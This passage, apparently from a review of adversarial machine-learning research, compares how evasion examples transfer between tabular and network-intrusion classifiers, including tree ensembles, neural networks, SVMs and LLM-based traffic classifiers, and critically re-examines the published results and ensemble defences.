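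TabICL is a second example of a model with a weakness that the gradient stage alone did not reveal. On the phishing data, its accuracy was 82.9% after that stage, but fell to 20.3% after the evolutionary search. Examples made on RLN, without using TabICL, were slightly more effective, reducing TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%.

Whether the random forest or XGBoost scores higher under attack also depends on the data. On the credit data, the forest scores higher under direct attack but slightly lower when transferred examples are also counted. It scores clearly higher on the phishing data and clearly lower on the intensive care data, partly because it caught only 49.3% of deaths there even without an attack, against 80.4% for XGBoost. Under direct attack, the forest retains 22% of its original recall on the intensive care data, compared with 44% for XGBoost.

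On all three data sets, the most damaging surrogate for each tree ensemble was a network or pretrained model, not the other tree ensemble. This contradicts the usual expectation that transfer is easier within a family, but the trees may have been poor surrogates because of the evolutionary search rather than their decision boundaries. A maximum-confidence attack such as Veritas would test them more fairly.

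These matrices probably overstate what an outsider could do, because the models learned from the same data. Djilani and colleagues measured this effect for the pretrained models by varying the surrogate's labelled rows. On the credit data, TabPFNv2 kept 9.2% when the surrogate had the target's rows, 32.6% when it had 10,000 other rows from the same source, and 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the target's rows. On the intensive-care data, the three figures were much closer, at 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

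### Card fraud: 34 examples out of 36

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a high transfer rate from a linear model to a random forest. Their FGSM attack lowered a logistic regression model's recall on fraudulent card payments from 92% to 56%. They then gave the 36 frauds that had evaded the model to a random forest trained on the same data, which missed 34 of them (94%).

With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 81% and 99%. The size of the perturbation is a bigger problem. FGSM moved all 30 features by 2.2, and 28 of these are principal components, which are derived from the original data and ordered from most to least variable. A shift of 2.2 is therefore far more extreme in the last component than in the first. It is trivial in the other two features, where it takes 2.2 off an amount of 19.73 and adds 2.2 seconds to a time. Fok and colleagues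 didn't test random changes of the same size, so the forest may have been reacting to unusual inputs rather than to anything it shares with logistic regression.

Oddly, recall stopped falling at 56%, however large the attack budget. A linear score keeps dropping as ε grows, so a large enough step should make the model misclassify every fraud. The model may have given the remaining frauds probabilities so close to 1 that their gradients rounded to exactly zero, in which case FGSM would not change them. The 36 examples would then be the frauds the model classified with the least confidence, and perhaps also the easiest to hide from a forest.

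### An intrusion study with a linear SVM

Recent work of this kind rarely includes SVMs, but *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tests one. The study trained fifteen detectors on network traffic records. One of them, called SGD after its training method, is a linear SVM because it uses the hinge loss with an ℓ2 penalty. Alatawi used eight attacks on a neural network to make adversarial examples from malicious flows, then tested all fifteen detectors on them.

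The published recall under attack understates the damage because it covers a mixture of 230,879 unmodified malicious flows and 205,224 modified ones. The forest's recall was 65% on the mixture and 97% on the unmodified flows, which implies that it caught only about 29% of the modified ones. The last column of the table applies this calculation to other detectors, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracy. All figures are approximate.

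| Detector | Normal flows flagged | Unmodified malicious flows caught | Modified malicious flows caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate network (direct attack) | 2% | 92% | 18% |
| Second neural network | 1% | 91% | 68% |
| Random forest | 1% | 97% | 29% |
| XGBoost | 1% | 97% | 48% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 6% | 98% | 75% |
| Linear SVM | 16% | 82% | 63% |
| Logistic regression | 16% | 78% | 55% |

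The same calculation gives an average evasion rate of 56% across the fifteen detectors, which matches the figure in the body of the paper but not the 41% in the abstract.

The SVM caught more than twice as many modified flows as the random forest, but it also raised sixteen times as many false alarms. A detector that flags traffic more readily will catch more flows, whether or not they have been modified. Setting every detector to the same false-alarm rate, as the malware studies did, would show how much of the SVM's advantage remains.

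The second neural network, the random forest and XGBoost can be compared more directly, since each flagged about 1% of normal flows. The neural network was the most resistant, even though the adversarial examples came from another neural network. XGBoost and LightGBM, both boosted-tree models, differ by 27 points, but LightGBM's higher false-alarm rate may account for some of the difference.

Alatawi allowed the attacks to change any feature, including ones that depend on the server's replies. When Zaro held such features fixed, the forest and boosted trees withstood nearly all the attacks. Some other intrusion studies can't be used to rank model families. For example, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacks a convolutional network directly but tests its random forest only on adversarial examples made on that network.

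### Three surrogates against language models

Language models can also classify traffic if each flow is written as a line of text. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) tested seven of them, with up to 32 billion parameters. The attacker could change only features that the sender of the traffic controls, such as the number of packets sent. Li made the examples on XGBoost with a form of PGD that estimates gradients from small changes to the input. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified flows that the attack flipped, averaged over ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.5.

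| Data | Language models | LightGBM | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6 | 32.0 | 0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1 | 47.8 | 22.2 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8 | 44.1 | 3.9 |

Averaging the last two columns would make language models appear the most vulnerable on all five data sets. They were clearly more vulnerable than LightGBM alone on two data sets, about as vulnerable on two and less vulnerable on one.

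The adversarial examples hardly affected the small neural network, but Li does not take this as a sign of robustness, because the tree ensemble used to generate them may be a poor surrogate for that network. The same examples often fooled language models, which are also neural networks, so tree ensembles can't be poor surrogates for neural networks in general. Testing the small network on examples generated with another small network would have settled whether it is robust.

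Li then repeated part of the experiment with two other surrogates. Averaged over eight combinations of data set and language model, examples made on XGBoost succeeded 50.1% of the time, those made on a neural network 49.6% and those made on logistic regression 50.5%. The surrogates differed much more in some individual combinations. Against one model on NSL-KDD, examples made on logistic regression succeeded 42% of the time and those made on the neural network 26%. Against another model on RT-IoT2022, examples made on XGBoost succeeded 59% of the time and those made on logistic regression 40%.

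A control in the same paper suggests another reason why the averages are so close. On RT-IoT2022, examples made on XGBoost fooled one language model 60.7% of the time, and random changes with the same budget fooled it 45.2% of the time. Random changes, which need no surrogate, therefore achieved about three quarters of the attack's success rate. When Li presented the flows in a different text format, random changes did at least as well as the attack. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the success rate on these data only from 47% to 58%. The language models seem sensitive to almost any change in the numbers they read, so the choice of surrogate has little effect.

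### A forest and XGBoost on two networks' traffic

Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of two network traffic data sets, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, and tested the adversarial examples made on each model against the other three. They used BoundaryAttack, which starts from an input that already fools the surrogate and moves it step by step towards the original input. Between models trained on the same data set, 89% to 100% of the examples transferred. Between models trained on different data sets, only 5% to 44% transferred, even though the researchers had reduced both data sets to the same ten features.

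The rates within a data set are much higher than those Djilani and colleagues found for the same two learning methods, where examples made on one tree ensemble lowered the other's recall by 10% to 39% of its original value. A forest and an XGBoost model can therefore be vulnerable to nearly all the same examples or to rather few of them, depending on the data, the attack and how far the attack may change an input.

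The drop between data sets matters to a real attacker, who rarely has traffic from the defender's network. Patil and colleagues attribute the drop to the two data sets occupying different regions of the feature space. A forest trained on one network's traffic may have thresholds far from any values in the other network's traffic.

### Does mixing families protect a system?

If different model families had different weaknesses, a defender could combine them so that an attacker had to fool several at once. Patil and colleagues conclude from their high transfer rates that combining families adds little when the models share training data. According to Alatawi's summary, two earlier intrusion detection studies that included SVMs had conflicting results. In one, a vote among an SVM, a decision tree and a random forest was not consistently better than the individual models, while in the other,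 a combination of five methods was more robust.

Alatawi's own ensemble combined seven tree-based detectors and two neural networks. Modified flows evaded it 60% of the time under a simple majority vote, 55% when the members' probabilities were averaged, and 52% when a further model was trained on the members' outputs. They evaded the individual members about 55% of the time on average, so combining the detectors made hardly any difference. One of the nine detectors was the surrogate, which gave the attacker an advantage.

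The nine-detector vote would have failed even without shared weaknesses like those in the five-model vote on digits. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, at the individual rates implied by the published recall, a majority would have been wrong about 63% of the time. A majority vote helps only when most members are usually right. The three detectors in the table that let the fewest modified flows through, LightGBM, the second neural network and the linear SVM, come from three different families. Even with independent errors, a vote among them would miss about 23% of modified flows, against 25% for LightGBM alone.

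Evasion rates depended more on the type of attack than on the type of vote used to combine the detectors. PGD and FGSM evaded them at least 95% of the time. JSMA, which changes only selected features, succeeded 13% of the time, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 9% of the time.

Alatawi's most successful defence uses a single model family. It combines many LightGBM models trained on adversarial examples, and only 3% of modified flows evaded it. But the training and test examples came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate. A separate classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which attack had produced an example, so the defence may have learned to recognise traces of those attacks. A better test would use an attack that it hadn't seen in training.

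Instead of taking a vote, a defender can also flag an input when any one model flags it. Recall is then at least as high as that of the best member. Suppose a lender already uses RLN and wants a second model for protection. Adding STG, another neural network, would keep recall on bad loans at 63.7% or higher against examples made on RLN. A forest comes from a different model family, but it catches only 7.8% of bad loans against the same examples. Measured transfer between models is therefore a better guide to choosing a partner than model family.

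Using both models also combines their false alarms. On the credit data, STG alone rejects about 36% of good loans and RLN about 37%, so together they would reject at least 37% and possibly as many as 73%. An attacker who knew about STG could also target both models at once, though STG still caught 52.6% of bad loans when the researchers attacked it directly.
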